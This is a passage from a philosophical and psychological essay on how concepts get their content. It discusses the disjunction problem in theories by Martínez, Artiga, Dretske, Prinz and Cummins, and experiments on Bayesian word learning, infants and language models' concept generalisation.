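4. If several mechanisms keep the seed together, use the one that brings in the fewest extra properties. More exactly, its cluster must fit inside the cluster of every other such mechanism.

The result is a cluster we already call "peach". We could have started with a different pair of properties, such as being round and non-poisonous, and usually reached the same cluster. If an experimenter shows Democritus a cardboard orange, the mechanism switches on and misrepresents the orange as a peach.

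Martínez's account improves on the view that a concept's content is a list of everything that activates the detector. On the list view, cardboard oranges must be added as soon as one activates the detector. Martínez's account excludes them because they had no part in making the detector worth having. Unlike Rupert's theory, it doesn't need a separate rule that only natural kinds can be candidates, since the detector's own history determines the kind.

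The fourth step, which is meant to exclude very large mechanisms, is the least secure. If the whole Earth were one self-regulating system, for example, that system would keep peaches together with the planet's iron core, and the core would become part of the content. Martínez admits that there may sometimes be no smallest cluster. Reproduction also depends on other mechanisms, such as those that maintain the soil and the oxygen in the air. Martínez suggests that we might separate these by noting that oxygen is more likely given hoverflies than hoverflies are given oxygen, but does not develop the idea.

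The pond example raises a further difficulty. The breeding of mallards keeps a duck's shape together with its edible flesh and the mallard drake's green head. The shared ancestry of all ducks keeps only the shape and flesh together. If shared ancestry counts as a mechanism, the fourth step seems to favour "duck" over "mallard", even for a learner that has never seen any other duck. Martínez also designed the procedure for simple, innate states, so to apply it to the mallard detector we would have to replace natural selection with whatever in the learner's past caused it to keep the detector.

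### The property that explains the others

Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, raises two other objections. First, whenever Democritus's ancestors found a peach, a certain pattern of light also reached their eyes, and Martínez's procedure does not exclude this pattern from the cluster. Second, animals seem to represent some things, such as the colour red, that may not be property clusters.

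Artiga's solution combines Millikan's approach with Martínez's. Artiga first asks, as Millikan does, what explains the past success of the system that uses the signal. Patterns of light don't explain it, so they are excluded. Several properties of the prey remain, and Artiga chooses the one that best explains why the others occur together. One way to judge this is to count how many of the others each property explains. For example, cystic fibrosis explains both the lung inflammation and the infertility of some patients, while neither symptom explains the disease, so cystic fibrosis better explains why they occur together.

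Dragonflies have neurons that stay silent unless a small target moves across their view in the right direction, and their attacks succeed about 95% of the time. If dragonflies ate only mosquitoes, the candidates for what these neurons represent would include "mosquito", "small thing", "nutritious thing" and "flying thing". Being a mosquito explains why something is small, nutritious and able to fly, while being small explains none of the other properties. The neurons would therefore represent mosquitoes, because that property explains the rest. By the same reasoning, honeybees that collect water to cool their hive represent water, because being H2O explains why what they collect is liquid and why it cools things as it evaporates. If only one property explains the success, such as redness, then that property is what is represented.

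In fact dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects. Being an aphid explains why some of this prey is nutritious, but it doesn't explain why mosquitoes are. Artiga concludes that the content is something like "aphid or mosquito or leafhopper", and that "bug" is a reasonable approximation in English. The same presumably applies to a frog with a varied diet. So the search for a single property can end in a list, though a different one from the list that the disjunction problem produces. Aphids are on the dragonfly's list because eating them helped dragonflies survive. The frog's list excludes pellets, however often frogs snap at them, because pellets have never helped a frog.

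One of Artiga's arguments for this view is that content should help to explain behaviour. On this view, toads snap at bits of cardboard because they falsely represent them as flies. But Neander can explain the same snap without any falsehood, since on her account the toad represents the cardboard as small, dark and moving, which it is. The content "fly" has an advantage only when we ask why snapping at such things usually gets the toad a meal.

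### Closeness to a typical case

Many human concepts seem to have no mechanism or hidden nature behind them. According to prototype theory, which grew out of Eleanor Rosch's work in the 1970s, people sort things by their similarity to a central example, or prototype. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin because it has more in common with the prototype.

Yet a penguin is no less a bird than a robin is. Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith concluded that typicality and membership must rest on different psychological processes. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership and Vagueness*, replies that both can depend on similarity if they depend on it in different ways. Typicality keeps rising as similarity rises, while membership stays at 0 up to a certain point, climbs through a borderline region and then stays at 1. Hampton gives one possible formula. Let S be a thing's similarity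 to the prototype, and let L and H be the lower and upper limits of the borderline region. The degree of membership is then

- 2[(S − L)/(H − L)]² in the lower half of the region, and
- 1 − 2[(H − S)/(H − L)]² in the upper half.

Suppose L is 0.4 and H is 0.8. A thing with a similarity of 0.5 is a member to degree 0.125, and one with a similarity of 0.7 is a member to degree 0.875. A penguin at 0.85 and a robin at 0.95 are both members to degree 1, although the robin is more typical.

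The evidence fits this picture quite well. Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg had collected typicality ratings and yes-or-no judgements for 482 items in 17 categories. When Hampton plotted the proportion of people who said yes against the average typicality rating, the points lay close to an S-shaped curve, as predicted. People were also most likely to change their minds about the borderline items when McCloskey and Glucksberg asked again a few weeks later. Still, people agreed with their own earlier answers more than they agreed with one another. In Hampton's example, if 60% of people say that chess is a sport, some people are probably unsure and others have firm but opposing views.

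For colours, the order of the cases is very stable. Hampton and two colleagues asked people to classify pairs of colours near the boundary between blue and purple, and the judgements went against the order of the colours only 8 times in nearly 6,000 trials. The order is less stable for categories such as "fruit" because similarity between their members has many dimensions. In an unpublished study, Hampton found that people's judgements of two borderline items in the same category were practically independent.

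These results describe how people classify things, but a theory of content also has to explain when they classify them correctly. If the detector represents similarity to a typical duck, then a perfect decoy is a correct case and an oil-soaked duck may not be. If similarity is only how the learner finds ducks, then accepting the decoy is an error and failing to detect the oil-soaked duck is a miss. The same S-shaped curve could appear in either case. Hampton's measure of membership can't distinguish the two, because it is the proportion of people who say yes, and everyone might say yes to a good decoy.

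Other evidence suggests that similarity is sometimes only a means of identifying what a concept represents. Hampton mentions, but sets aside, studies in which typicality doesn't match classification, and others in which people's beliefs about a thing's underlying nature affect how they classify it. Someone who learns that a "duck" is plastic will normally stop calling it a duck, even though it looks the same. A comparable discovery about chess is harder to imagine. Once we know how people play chess and what they use the word "sport" for, there may be nothing more to find out about whether chess is a sport, and closeness to typical sports could be all that the concept of sport represents.

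### Success in new cases

To be a better candidate for the concept's content than a list of cases, a single property should explain why the learner also succeeds in new cases. We have to be able to recognise success without already knowing the content, so success must be something like getting a meal or making a prediction that comes true.

Suppose the learner with the mallard detector hunts what it detects. After eating several mallards, it catches and eats a teal, a small duck of a kind it has never met. The teal is edible because it is a duck, and ducks inherit much the same flesh from their common ancestors. A list of the kinds the learner has already met doesn't include teal, so it makes the meal look like luck. We could add teal to the list, but only after the learner had eaten one. "Duck or decoy" covers the teal, but the decoys add nothing to the explanation. If we knew only that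 an object was a duck or a decoy, we would have to find out which before we could explain why it was edible.

The content "duck-looking thing" explains why the detector activates for the teal, but it explains why a meal follows only if we add that most duck-looking things on the pond are ducks. "Small, dark, moving thing" has the same limitation for the frog. This is a reason to prefer the more ambitious contents when explaining success, though Neander's modest content may still be the right one for explaining how the frog's eyes and brain pick out a target.

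Sometimes no single property passes the test. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals, and learning about the chemistry of one does not help someone predict the chemistry of the other, so the best account of "jade" may be a list of the two minerals. More than one property can also pass. Being a mallard explains the learner's success with next year's mallards just as well as being a duck does, and the two properties differ only for birds that were missing from the training set, such as teal.

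## Does the training period fix the content?

The mallard learner met no teal while its detector was forming, so we can't tell from its successes whether the detector represents mallards or ducks. In 1981 Dretske proposed that a detector gets its content during training and keeps it afterwards, so that a later response to the wrong thing is an error.

### Dretske's 1981 proposal

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, summarises the theory, which has four main premises.

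1. A signal carries the information that a thing has a certain property only if it indicates this in Dretske's strict sense, with a probability of 1. Without the signal, the probability must be lower.
2. Learning a concept creates an internal structure that responds consistently to one piece of information, such as the information that something is a bird.
3. The structure's content is the information it developed to carry.
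4. Later activations of the structure keep that content, even when they do not carry the information.

Dretske explains the last premise by comparing the structure to a symbol on a map. A patch of blue ink means there is water in a certain place, because mapmakers use blue ink to carry that information. If a careless mapmaker prints a blue patch over dry land, the patch still means water, and the map is wrong. Dretske thinks that learning gives neurons a similar job, although nobody assigns it to them. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, and gives feedback until the child can pick out the birds. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", a structure that developed to carry information about birds has activated when no bird is present, and the child has a false belief.

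Dretske gives three reasons for the strict requirement that the probability be 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could give a probability of 0.91 to each of two facts but only 0.82 to both together, so it would carry the information that each is true but not that both are. Information would also be lost as it passed from one signal to the next, since two steps that are each 91% reliable may be only 83% reliable together. Finally, information should be enough for knowledge, but if a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you don't know that a ball you draw without looking is red.

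A signal usually carries many pieces of information at once. For example, a signal that something is a mallard also carries the information that it is a duck and a bird. Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, explains that Dretske takes the content to be the most specific piece, from which all the others follow. So if the detector carried the information "mallard" throughout its training, its content is "mallard" rather than "duck".

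### Which possibilities count

Suppose that only mallards activated the detector during training. On Dretske's account, this doesn't establish that its content is "mallard" and that its twenty later responses to other ducks and decoys are errors, because he does not count accidental correlations as information. If every sphere in some region happens to be plastic, a state that depends on an object being spherical doesn't carry the information that the object is plastic. Similarly, if it was just luck that no teal landed on the pond, the detector never carried the information that something was a mallard.

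To apply the definition, we therefore have to decide what could have happened. Dretske calls the conditions we treat as fixed "channel conditions". For example, a voltmeter carries information about voltage only if we ignore the possibility that its spring will suddenly weaken. The table shows how the mallard detector's content depends on what could have appeared on the pond during its training.

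| What could have turned up | Most specific information | Later errors |
|---|---|---|
| only mallards | mallard | 20 |
| mallards and other ducks | duck | 8 |
| mallards and decoys | mallard or decoy | 12 |
| mallards, other ducks and decoys | duck or decoy | 0 |

Dretske admits that there is "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in deciding what to treat as fixed, but argues that our ordinary concept of knowledge has the same feature. This is a reasonable defence of a theory of knowledge, but it works less well for a theory of content, because what we treat as fixed then determines which responses are mistakes.

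Dretske also considers a child who learns to recognise water. Every sample of water contains oxygen, but the child hasn't acquired a concept of oxygen-containing things, because rust and air contain oxygen too and the child won't respond to them. The concept's content depends on which features of the samples cause the response. This is a good way to exclude "contains oxygen", but it also counts against "mallard", because some other ducks and decoys evidently share whichever features of mallards activate the learner's detector.

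### When training ends

The theory needs a boundary between the period that fixes the content and the later period in which errors can occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Fodor's objection that there is no principled place to draw it. Children mix correct and incorrect uses of a word for a long time before they settle on the correct one, if they ever do, and some learning goes on for life.

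If training ends only when the detector stops changing, the mistakes that a learner later corrects count as correct responses, though they are among the clearest examples of error we have. Suppose the mallard learner stops responding to decoys a year later, after finding that they are plastic. Its earlier responses to them would then fall within training, so they would have helped to fix the content and would not be errors.

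*Meaning Seminar Notes Week 6* adds that Dretske's theory seems to get learning backwards. We normally expect errors to be most common at the beginning and to decrease with learning, yet the theory allows no errors until learning is over. The notes suggest a reply for Dretske: an early response can be a mistake because it is bad for the animal, as when it runs from something harmless, without being a false representation. This reply is consistent, but the notes express doubt that it is plausible.

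### Mice, shrews and what would have happened

Even with a sharp boundary, a harder problem remains. Suppose a learner sees only mice during training, and its detector activates for all of them. The day after training ends, a shrew runs past and activates the detector. Dretske would like to say that the learner has mistaken the shrew for a mouse.

But the learner hasn't changed since the day before, so a shrew running past then would have activated the detector too. Information depends on lawful probabilities and not just on what happened to turn up, so the absence of shrews from the training set makes no difference. The probability of a mouse, given activation, was below 1 all along, and the detector carried the information "mouse or shrew". The later response to the shrew is therefore correct, and the disjunction problem remains unsolved.

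The actual encounters alone cannot fix the content, because any finite set of encounters fits many contents. If a learner meets a hundred mice, each one is a case of "mouse", but also of "mouse or shrew" and of "mouse or anything not yet met". Dretske appealed to lawful connections partly to avoid relying on what the learner happened to meet.

Another reply is that a teacher would have corrected the learner if a shrew had appeared during training. This may well be true, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it relies on what the teacher meant the learner to learn. The teacher's intentions already have content, and the aim was to explain how brain states come to have content at all. For the mallard detector, we would have to ask whether the teacher had mallards or ducks in mind, and we would then need to explain what fixes the content of the teacher's thought.

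Dretske's theory explains error better when something has changed since training. If the learner's eyesight fails and geese begin to activate the detector, these responses can be errors because geese would not have activated it during training. The theory has most difficulty with look-alikes that a healthy learner meets in the same conditions as in training, such as the shrew and the decoys.

### Imperfect training

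Fodor's objection allows for a training period in which only the right things activate the detector. In *Covariance III*, his chapter on Dretske, Cummins doubts that there are such periods, since organisms seem to learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it. Suppose that 199 mallards and one floating log activated the detector during training. The probability of a mallard, given activation, was then below 1 (at most 0.995), so the most specific information the detector carried was something like "mallard or log". Cummins points out that if we say real learning requires becoming perfect, we have no reason to think it ever takes place.

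Slater makes a similar point about Dretske's 1986 version of the theory, which assumed that anything an animal learns to treat as a sign of some condition really is a sign of it. Slater calls an animal that learns this way a Perfect Learner, and observes that real animals don't. They develop aversions to harmless foods with unfamiliar tastes, and keep avoiding things long after the danger has passed.

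A probability of 1 is not enough for learning either. Slater describes an experiment by the psychologist Robert Rescorla with two groups of rats. In both groups, a shock accompanied every tone, so the probability of a shock, given a tone, was 1. One group also received many shocks without the tone. Rescorla measured learning by whether the tone later made the rats press a bar less often. The rats with the extra shocks did not press less, although they had received more shocks in total. Their learning depended on how often shocks came without the tone, which Dretske's definition ignores.

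Several other philosophers, including Peter Godfrey-Smith, consider a probability of 1 too strict. In *Indication and adaptation* (1992), Godfrey-Smith also argued against Dretske's next theory, an attempt to derive representation from correlation and function together.

### Recruitment by reward

Dretske set out that theory in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, introduce it with a friend's garage door that opens on a hot day. One explanation is that the heat bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the motor. Another explains why the thermostat controls the garage door and not, say, the furnace. Perhaps the friend found that opening the door cools the house. Dretske calls the first kind of cause a triggering cause and the second a structuring cause.

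Content belongs in the second kind of explanation. For example, a rat is in a cage where pressing a lever produces food only when a light is on. Some state of the rat's brain already indicates that the light is on, but at first it has no effect on whether the rat presses the lever. Eventually the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on and gets food. After this happens repeatedly, the brain state comes to cause pressing, which it would not have done if the food hadn't depended on the light. In Dretske's terms, learning has recruited the state to control a movement because of what the state indicates, and so the state has acquired the function of indicating that the light is on. If something activates the state while the light is off, it still has this function, so it misrepresents the light as being on.

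This is an improvement in several ways. The state acquires its content when it takes control of the behaviour, which can happen before training ends, although the change is gradual and has no exact moment. The theory also explains why content matters, since what the state indicates is part of why the rat presses the lever. Indication is also less demanding than information was in 1981, because it can depend on local conditions. Where only visitors ring doorbells, a ring indicates a visitor, and if something keeps all other ducks away from the pond, the detector can indicate mallards there.

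The shrew example still raises a problem, however. *Meaning Seminar Notes Week 6* simplifies an argument of Cummins's using imaginary stinging animals called furms. An animal called Buster gets stung by a furm and learns to run away from furms. A model furm, or "murm", does not sting, but it would set off the same internal state in Buster as a real one. The state therefore never indicated furms, only "furms or murms". So the theory cannot say that the state was recruited because it indicated furms and thereby acquired the function of indicating them.

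### Properties that always occur together

Even if the state indicates each of two properties, reward may not determine which one the state has the function of indicating. In *Building Belief* (1990), Stich describes an experimenter who closes one switch to turn on the light in a rat's cage and another to connect the bar to the food dispenser. The state that makes the rat press the bar therefore indicates that the light is on, that each switch is closed and that pressing the bar will produce food. All of these were true every time the rat was rewarded. Stich can't see which of them the state has the function of indicating, and says that Dretske relies on an intuitive idea of function that doesn't settle the matter.

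Stich also gives a less artificial example. Fido is a dog whose owner, Clyde, beats him when drunk. Clyde also fumbles with the door lock when he is drunk, and Fido has learned to hide in the basement when he hears that sound. Fido's inner state might have the function of indicating the sound, the fumbling, Clyde's drunkenness, Clyde's bad mood or the beating Fido will get if he stays.

The record of rewards can't distinguish between such candidates. Suppose the mallard learner caught and ate sixty mallards during training. Each meal was a reward for responding to a mallard, but also for responding to a duck and to a duck-looking thing. Any learning process that depends only on what the learner sensed and what it received would have gone the same way, whichever of the three we regard as the target.

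Still, we can ask which property produced the rewards. The food in the cage came because of the second switch, not the light. Clyde beats Fido because he is drunk and nasty, and would beat him just as hard if he had no trouble with the lock. For the mallard learner, this test favours "duck" over "duck-looking thing", because a mallard's looks don't make it edible. It also gives some support to "duck" over "mallard", since a teal would have been just as good a meal, but that comparison depends on facts about teal, which had no part in the learner's history. If we ask instead what caused the response, the light, the sound of the lock and the mallard's appearance are the better candidates. The dispute over whether the frog represents food or small, dark, moving things therefore arises again for learned detectors.

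Stich raises another problem, with indication itself. Monarch butterflies taste foul, and a bird that eats one quickly learns to avoid them. Viceroy butterflies look like monarchs, but Stich supposes that they lack the foul substance. At one end of a region there are only monarchs, while at the other both species are common. Birds that can't tell them apart seem to have an internal state that indicates "monarch" at the first end and "monarch or viceroy" at the second. Viceroys become gradually more common in between, and there is no principled point at which what the state indicates changes. When a bird in the middle avoids a rare viceroy, nothing seems to settle whether it has made a mistake. The strict 1981 definition requires a probability of 1. If one in a thousand of the butterflies that look like monarchs were a viceroy, the probability of a monarch would be only 0.999, so the content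 would be "monarch or viceroy" and the bird would not be mistaken.

### The first thing that caused the concept

The philosopher Jesse Prinz uses only the very beginning of the learning history to fix a concept's content. As Artiga (2012) explains in *Prinz's Theory of Conceptual Content*, Prinz holds that a concept represents Xs if it meets two conditions. First, other things being equal, Xs would cause the concept in all nearby possible situations in which the person has it. Second, an X was the concept's "incipient cause", the thing that first gave rise to it.

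According to Prinz, the first condition restricts a person's monarch concept to monarchs and their mimics, and excludes butterflies in general. The second excludes the mimics, as long as the concept began with a monarch. Decoys might likewise satisfy the first condition for the mallard detector, but a mallard caused the detector to form, so its responses to decoys would be errors. It wouldn't matter when training ended or whether a decoy would have activated the detector on the last day of training.

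Artiga objects that the first cause may not have been typical. Suppose someone sees a caiman, forms a concept, and applies it to crocodiles for the rest of their life. It seems clear they now have a concept of crocodiles. On Prinz's theory, though, they have misapplied it to every crocodile they have ever seen.

Prinz can reply that the crocodiles gave rise to a new concept, but he then has to explain when it began. If it began with the first crocodile, a new concept should also begin whenever a new kind of thing activates an existing one, and nobody could ever misapply a concept. If it began later, the person classified one crocodile wrongly and the next one correctly. Artiga thinks it more plausible that the meaning changed gradually, but a theory that relies on a single first cause can't allow this. "Jade" raises a similar problem. Unless the person defers to experts about its meaning,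 the theory implies that it means either jadeite or nephrite, depending on which mineral they saw first.

Artiga also gives a case in which both conditions hold but the result still seems wrong. John damaged his sight in an accident as a child and can't tell oranges from tangerines. He uses one concept for both, and an orange happened to cause it first. In most nearby possible situations he had no accident, and in those situations only oranges cause the concept. Prinz's theory seems to imply that John's actual concept means "orange", while Artiga thinks it means "orange or tangerine". Prinz could say that John would have had a different concept without the accident, but he would then need a way to identify concepts that doesn't rely on their contents.

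The caiman case is the more damaging of the two because it doesn't require us to judge what John's concept would have been in other circumstances. It is hard to see why the first encounter should count for more than the next five hundred. Prinz's verdict on the mallard detector is attractive mainly because the learner's other examples were all mallards too.

### Broomhilda and the missing mouse

In all these theories, the learner meets at least one example of what its concept is supposed to represent. Cummins describes a learner who doesn't. A tribe needs mice for a potion and teaches all its children to catch them. Mice are so rare that perhaps nobody has seen one for generations, so the children practise on shrews. One of them, Broomhilda, has never seen a mouse and wouldn't recognise one. But she knows that mice and shrews differ, because mice work in the potion and shrews don't.

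Cummins says that the state Broomhilda acquires means "mouse" and is in error when shrews activate it. If so, her training set contains only errors, because every example was a shrew. Dretske's 1981 theory would make the state mean "shrew", because that is the information her training developed it to carry, and her first mouse would be the mistake. Prinz's theory gives the same result as Dretske's, because a shrew first caused the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar case, in which someone learns to apply a concept to dogs by observing only foxes, and we would not want the concept to mean "fox".

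Cummins was actually arguing against a later theory of Fodor's, which says that mistaken activations depend on correct ones but not the other way round. In Broomhilda's case, each kind depends on the other. Nobody would have trained her on shrews if the tribe had not wanted mice, and without the shrews she could not have responded to mice.

The case is persuasive largely because the tribe has a purpose and Broomhilda has a belief about the potion that mice satisfy and shrews do not. Cummins considers the reply that her concept is then a combination of others rather than a basic one, and answers that we could invent a similar story for a concept like "puce". But without the purpose and the belief, she is just a girl who has caught a lot of shrews, and we have little reason to say she has a concept of mice. So the case shows that other facts about a learner can outweigh the training examples,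 but not that the examples count for nothing when there are no such facts.

### What a history of mallards rules out

The mallard learner has no potion to think about, so we can assume that its examples didn't stand in for something else. Its training history then rules out many possible contents. The content can't be "goose", because every response during training would have been wrong. It can't be "drake" if the training set also included hens. It also can't be "thing that contains carbon", because the learner ignores twigs, which contain carbon just as mallards do.

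The training period doesn't decide between "mallard", "duck", "duck-looking thing" and "duck or decoy", because every training case meets all four conditions. Adding ten thousand more mallards wouldn't help, since they would meet all four too. A teal or a decoy would meet only some of the conditions. But the detector activates for some teal and some decoys, and an activation doesn't by itself show whether it was correct. To use these cases to choose between the contents, we would also need some sign of success or failure that is independent of the detector.

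## How the range of training examples shapes generalisation

Training examples that are all mallards can't rule out the concept "duck", however many there are, but they may make the learner less willing to apply the concept being learned to a teal. Psychologists have found that the range of examples affects what people, including infants, accept as instances of a concept. No experiment on acceptance can show, without a further premise, whether the range also affects what the concept means, and so which of those acceptances are correct.

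### How much a few labels leave open

Suppose a learner describes each object by three yes-or-no features: whether it is duck-shaped, whether it is alive and whether it has a green head. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of object. If we treat a concept as the set of kinds it includes, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible concepts, because each kind can be in or out.

A teacher now labels live mallard drakes and live mallard hens as examples of the concept, and live water voles as non-examples. Each of the three labels halves the number of possible concepts, so 32 remain. The labels settle that a live duck without a green head counts, but not whether a brown plastic decoy does, since 16 of the remaining concepts include brown decoys and 16 exclude them. The same is true of each of the other four unlabelled kinds. A learner that gave all 32 concepts equal weight would have no reason to accept or reject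 any unlabelled kind.

The number of possible concepts grows quickly as features are added. Yudkowsky's *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* adapts a textbook example about good days for tennis, in which four features of the weather give 24 kinds of day and 16,777,216 possible concepts. Forty yes-or-no features give over a trillion kinds of object, and a learner open to every concept would have to see every kind to identify the right one.

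Learners avoid this by favouring some concepts over others before they see any examples, which is called a learning bias. The tennis example uses a strict bias, in which every rule must either require a particular value for a feature or ignore that feature. This leaves only 109 concepts. In the pond example, the same format allows 28, and only two of them fit the teacher's three labels: "duck-shaped" and "duck-shaped and alive". One labelled decoy would rule out one of them. Even with forty features, about 64 examples could be enough if each one ruled out half of the remaining rules.

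Restricting a learner to this format also makes some concepts impossible to learn. The format cannot express "sunny or warm", so the learner could never acquire a disjunctive concept of that sort. Which concepts are unlearnable depends on the features the learner starts with, much as in Goodman's puzzle about "grue".

People can learn "A or B" categories, but they find it easier when the members have something simple in common. In a 1961 experiment, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins used eight objects that differed in three two-valued features. People sorted them into two groups of four and learned after each guess whether it was right. They made the fewest errors when a single feature separated the groups. A rule like "black triangles or white squares" was harder, and the hardest grouping was one that people more or less had to memorise object by object.

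### The size principle

Xu and Tenenbaum's *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (2007) describes a learner whose bias towards some concepts over others is a matter of degree. The learner gives each candidate concept a prior probability, which is how plausible the concept was before any examples. It multiplies this by the likelihood, the probability of seeing those examples if the concept were the right one, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. To estimate how likely it is that a new object falls under the learned concept, it adds up the rescaled probabilities of all the candidates that include both that object and the examples.

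The likelihood depends on how the examples were chosen. If someone draws them independently and at random from a concept that covers K things, each particular draw has probability 1/K, and a particular series of n draws has probability (1/K)ⁿ. A smaller concept therefore makes the same examples more probable, and its advantage grows with every example. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle.

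Suppose there are 100 kinds of duck, 10 of them kinds of mallard. One mallard has a likelihood of 1/10 under "mallard" and 1/100 under "duck", so it favours the narrower concept by 10 to 1. Three mallards favour it by 1,000 to 1. These figures leave out the learner's prior beliefs, which the table adds for a learner that considers only these two concepts and initially thinks "duck" 50 times as likely as "mallard".

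| Mallards seen | Support for "mallard" from the examples | Odds after adding the prior | Probability of accepting a teal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 1 | 5 to 1 for "duck" | 0.83 |
| 2 | 100 to 1 | 2 to 1 for "mallard" | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1,000 to 1 | 20 to 1 for "mallard" | 0.05 |

Three mallards in a row would be a suspicious coincidence if the examples came from ducks in general, so the second and third mallards made "mallard" more likely to be the right concept than it was after the first. They didn't rule out "duck", since both concepts fit every example. A learner that only eliminated refuted concepts would therefore have learned nothing from them. Tracking correlations wouldn't have helped either, because every example was both a mallard and a duck.

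A learner that uses the size principle still needs a bias. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that if every possible set of objects had the same prior probability, the best concept would always be the set of examples itself, and the learner would not generalise at all.

The principle also fails when the examples aren't a random sample of the concept. Suppose a learner visits a pond where only mallards live, and someone tells it that each bird it meets is an example of the concept. It would have met the same birds whether the concept was "mallard" or "duck", so even ten thousand birds wouldn't change the odds between the two. Psychologists call this weak sampling, as opposed to strong sampling, where the examples are drawn from the concept itself. Three sightings of the same drake also don't count as three independent draws. A teacher who picks only the most typical ducks gives a misleading sample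 too, unless the learner allows for it.

### Words taught with one example or three

Xu and Tenenbaum tested these ideas by teaching people invented words. In the first experiment, 22 students saw one or three examples of a "fep", then picked out the other feps from 24 photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. A single example might be a Dalmatian, while a set of three might be all Dalmatians, three different kinds of dog, or three different kinds of animal.

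Two further experiments each tested 36 children aged three and four, using toys. In the second, the experimenter named the single object three times in the one-example condition, so both groups heard the word equally often. The table shows the percentage of other members of the same everyday category that people accepted, such as other breeds of dog after seeing a Dalmatian, averaged over the animals, vegetables and vehicles.

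| Learners | After one example | After three of the same narrow kind | After three from across the everyday category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 76% | 16% | 91% |
| Children choosing freely | 31% | 13% | 47% |
| Children asked about each toy | 40% | 6% | 75% |

People were much less willing to accept other breeds after three Dalmatian examples than after one, although every example was consistent with "dog". With a wider sample, acceptance rose from 31% to 47%, but the rise was not statistically significant. When the three examples were different kinds of animal, adults accepted 87% of the remaining animals. Naming one toy three times didn't have the same effect as naming three toys, so the children were not just responding to how often they heard the word.

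Adults generalised from one example to the whole everyday category far more readily than children did. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that this preference may come from long experience of how people use words. If so, part of the bias a learner brings to one sample comes from earlier ones.

Later studies broadly confirmed the one-versus-three effect but questioned its cause. Spencer and colleagues had reported in 2011 that it reversed when people saw the three examples one after another. In *Still Suspicious*, Lewis and Frank (2018) ran 12 experiments with 50 people each and traced the reversal mainly to the order of the trials. When the one-example trials came first, the effect was large whether people saw the examples together or in sequence. When the three-example trials came first, it disappeared or reversed, perhaps because people treated the later single example as a fourth. But giving the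 single example a different name made no difference, which weakens that explanation. In *Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation*, Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015) largely avoided the problem of trial order by testing different people in each condition. With 511 participants, they found the effect whether the examples appeared together or in sequence, and even when the three examples were identical.

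In *Word learning as category formation*, Caplan (2025) reanalysed existing data and concluded that the number of examples and their timing each affect generalisation. Caplan also built a model that reproduces both effects without comparing a whole set of candidate concepts. The model constructs a single meaning for the word from the features of the objects presented, and revises it only when a new example doesn't fit well enough. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people who see a narrow range of examples apply the word narrowly, but much weaker evidence that they calculate anything like (1/K)ⁿ.

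How people generalise also depends on who chose the examples. In a companion study to the word experiments, adults and children ended up with the same three labelled objects, but in one condition a teacher had chosen all three and in the other the learners had chosen two of them. People generalised more narrowly when the teacher chose, as the difference between strong and weak sampling predicts. Lewis and Frank (2016), in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, repeated the study five times. All five results went in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant, and the combined estimate was about a third of the effect originally found in adults. The effect is modest, but it means that the examples alone don't determine what a learner will accept. Choe and Papafragou (2023) found that people's guesses about narrow word meanings also depended on whether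 they saw alternatives with their own names. Unnamed alternatives did not have this effect.

### Numbers and a learner without a prior

In the number game, people see a few numbers that follow a hidden rule and judge which other numbers up to 100 follow it. After seeing 2, 16 and 4, they tend to favour powers of two over even numbers. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave 255 sets of examples to OpenAI's language model o1-mini and compared its answers with people's. After seeing a single number, people extended the concept to nearby numbers and to numbers that shared a simple property, such as being multiples of 5, while the model mostly accepted only the number it had seen.

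Bazigaran and Sohn then fitted several versions of a Bayesian learner to the answers, measuring the mismatch on a scale from 0 to 1. A version with no prior, which chose the concept with the highest likelihood, fitted o1-mini best, with a mismatch of 0.42. The same version fitted people worst, with a mismatch of 0.66, compared with 0.30 for the best full version. So o1-mini behaved rather like the learner with no useful bias, for which the best concept is just the examples.

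In *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025) tested five other models on numbers and on lists of cities. When the prompt only asked the question, the models showed no strong preference for the smallest concept that fitted the examples. The preference began to appear once the prompt listed the relevant properties of each number or city, and in the number game GPT-4o then came very close to human judgements. These models seem to have lacked a suitable set of candidate concepts to choose from. Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so the results illustrate what a bias contributes to learning but are weak evidence about current models.

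### Infants who saw only cats or only dogs

Infants too young to learn words show a similar effect of range. In *Evidence for representations of perceptually similar natural categories* (1993), Quinn, Eimas and Rosenkrantz showed 24 infants aged three and four months six pairs of photographs for 15 seconds each. Half the infants saw only cats and half saw only dogs. Each infant then saw a new cat next to a new dog. Infants tend to look longer at what is unfamiliar, so looking longer at the kind of animal they hadn't seen suggests that they have formed a category that excludes it.

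The infants who had seen cats spent 65% of their looking time on the new dog, while those who had seen dogs spent 50% on the new cat. Seeing cats seems to have produced a category that excluded dogs, and seeing dogs one that didn't exclude cats. Other infants showed no general preference for dogs over cats. But the difference between the two groups was not itself statistically significant, because the scores of the infants who had seen dogs varied so much.

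The dog photographs were also more varied than the cat photographs, judging by the infants' mothers' ratings of how typical each animal was. Quinn and colleagues therefore chose dogs that varied only as much as the cats had and showed them to two new groups of twelve infants. The two groups spent 63% and 65% of their looking time on the new cat. Seeing a narrower range of dogs was enough for the infants to form a category that excluded cats.

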